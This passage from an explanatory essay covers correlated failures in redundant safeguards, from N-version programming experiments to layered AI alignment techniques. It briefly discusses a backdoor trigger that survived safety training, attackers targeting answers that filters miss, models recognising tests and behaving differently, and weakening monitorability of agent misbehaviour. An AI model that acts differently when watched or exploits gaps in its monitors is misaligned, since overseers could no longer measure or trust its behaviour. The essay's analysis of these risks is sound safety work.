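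Butler and Finelli (1991) make the same point in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* about a system of three programs that vote on each output. Each program fails on one in a million inputs, and the system receives one input a second. The chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but could be as high as about 1% if they don't.

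### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In multiversion programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on the same million inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed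 together on only about 130 inputs.

The experiment's failure counts are inconsistent with independence, but they also show that voting can help a great deal. Averaged over every possible group of three versions, a majority vote would have failed on about 37 of the million inputs, compared with about 700 for a single version, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold.

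Supporters of multiversion programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson describe it as a test of one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains why that aspect matters. Redundancy works well against physical wear in hardware, where failures are generally independent, but it does not immediately follow that redundancy works well against design faults in software.

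The method used to be limited mainly to safety-critical systems because of its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply. But if one language model writes all of them, it may misread the specification the same way each time, so the versions could share more failures than the students' programs did.

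### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Developers of AI systems also combine imperfect protections, a strategy known as defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

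Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique might not provide safety. The techniques include training on human ratings, debate, and Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The failure modes include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and developers' unwillingness to accept a technique's cost or loss of performance.

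They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes but still differ noticeably. This is a theoretical judgement about which conditions would defeat which techniques, so it doesn't give developers a correlation they could use in a calculation. They also cite an experiment in which three standard kinds of training together failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour from a language model.

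Repeating the same check can have a similar weakness. Buhl and colleagues would accept the agent's research paper only if a checking model found it true in each of several debates. This helps against random mistakes, but a false claim that exploits a consistent bias in the simulated judge could pass every time.

Partly dependent safeguards are still worth having. In the example with subtle answers, adding two safeguards to the first cuts the miss rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Dung and Mai argue that developers should often favour techniques that fail in different circumstances, even over techniques that fail less often. A second filter that misses 5% of dangerous answers may therefore add more protection than one that misses 1%, if the 1% filter misses mostly the same answers as the first. The developer can measure the combined protection by testing all the safeguards together,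 though a clean result has the same limits as in any other test.

### Tests that resemble use

A limit on the average from a fixed test also holds only if the test resembles actual use. This matters for safeguards because attackers will look for the cases that the safeguards miss. If attackers learn to produce only subtle dangerous answers, each safeguard in the example misses a tenth of them, and all three together miss one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000.

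The model may also behave differently in a test. If it can recognise a test, the test requests must differ in some way from ordinary ones, so its behaviour in the test may not be typical of its behaviour in use.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. It also says the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction. Without that estimate, a developer can't correct the measured failure rate for the difference between test and use.

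Learning from actual use avoids this problem, since the developer measures the loss where it occurs. But people or monitoring systems must then notice the errors. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.
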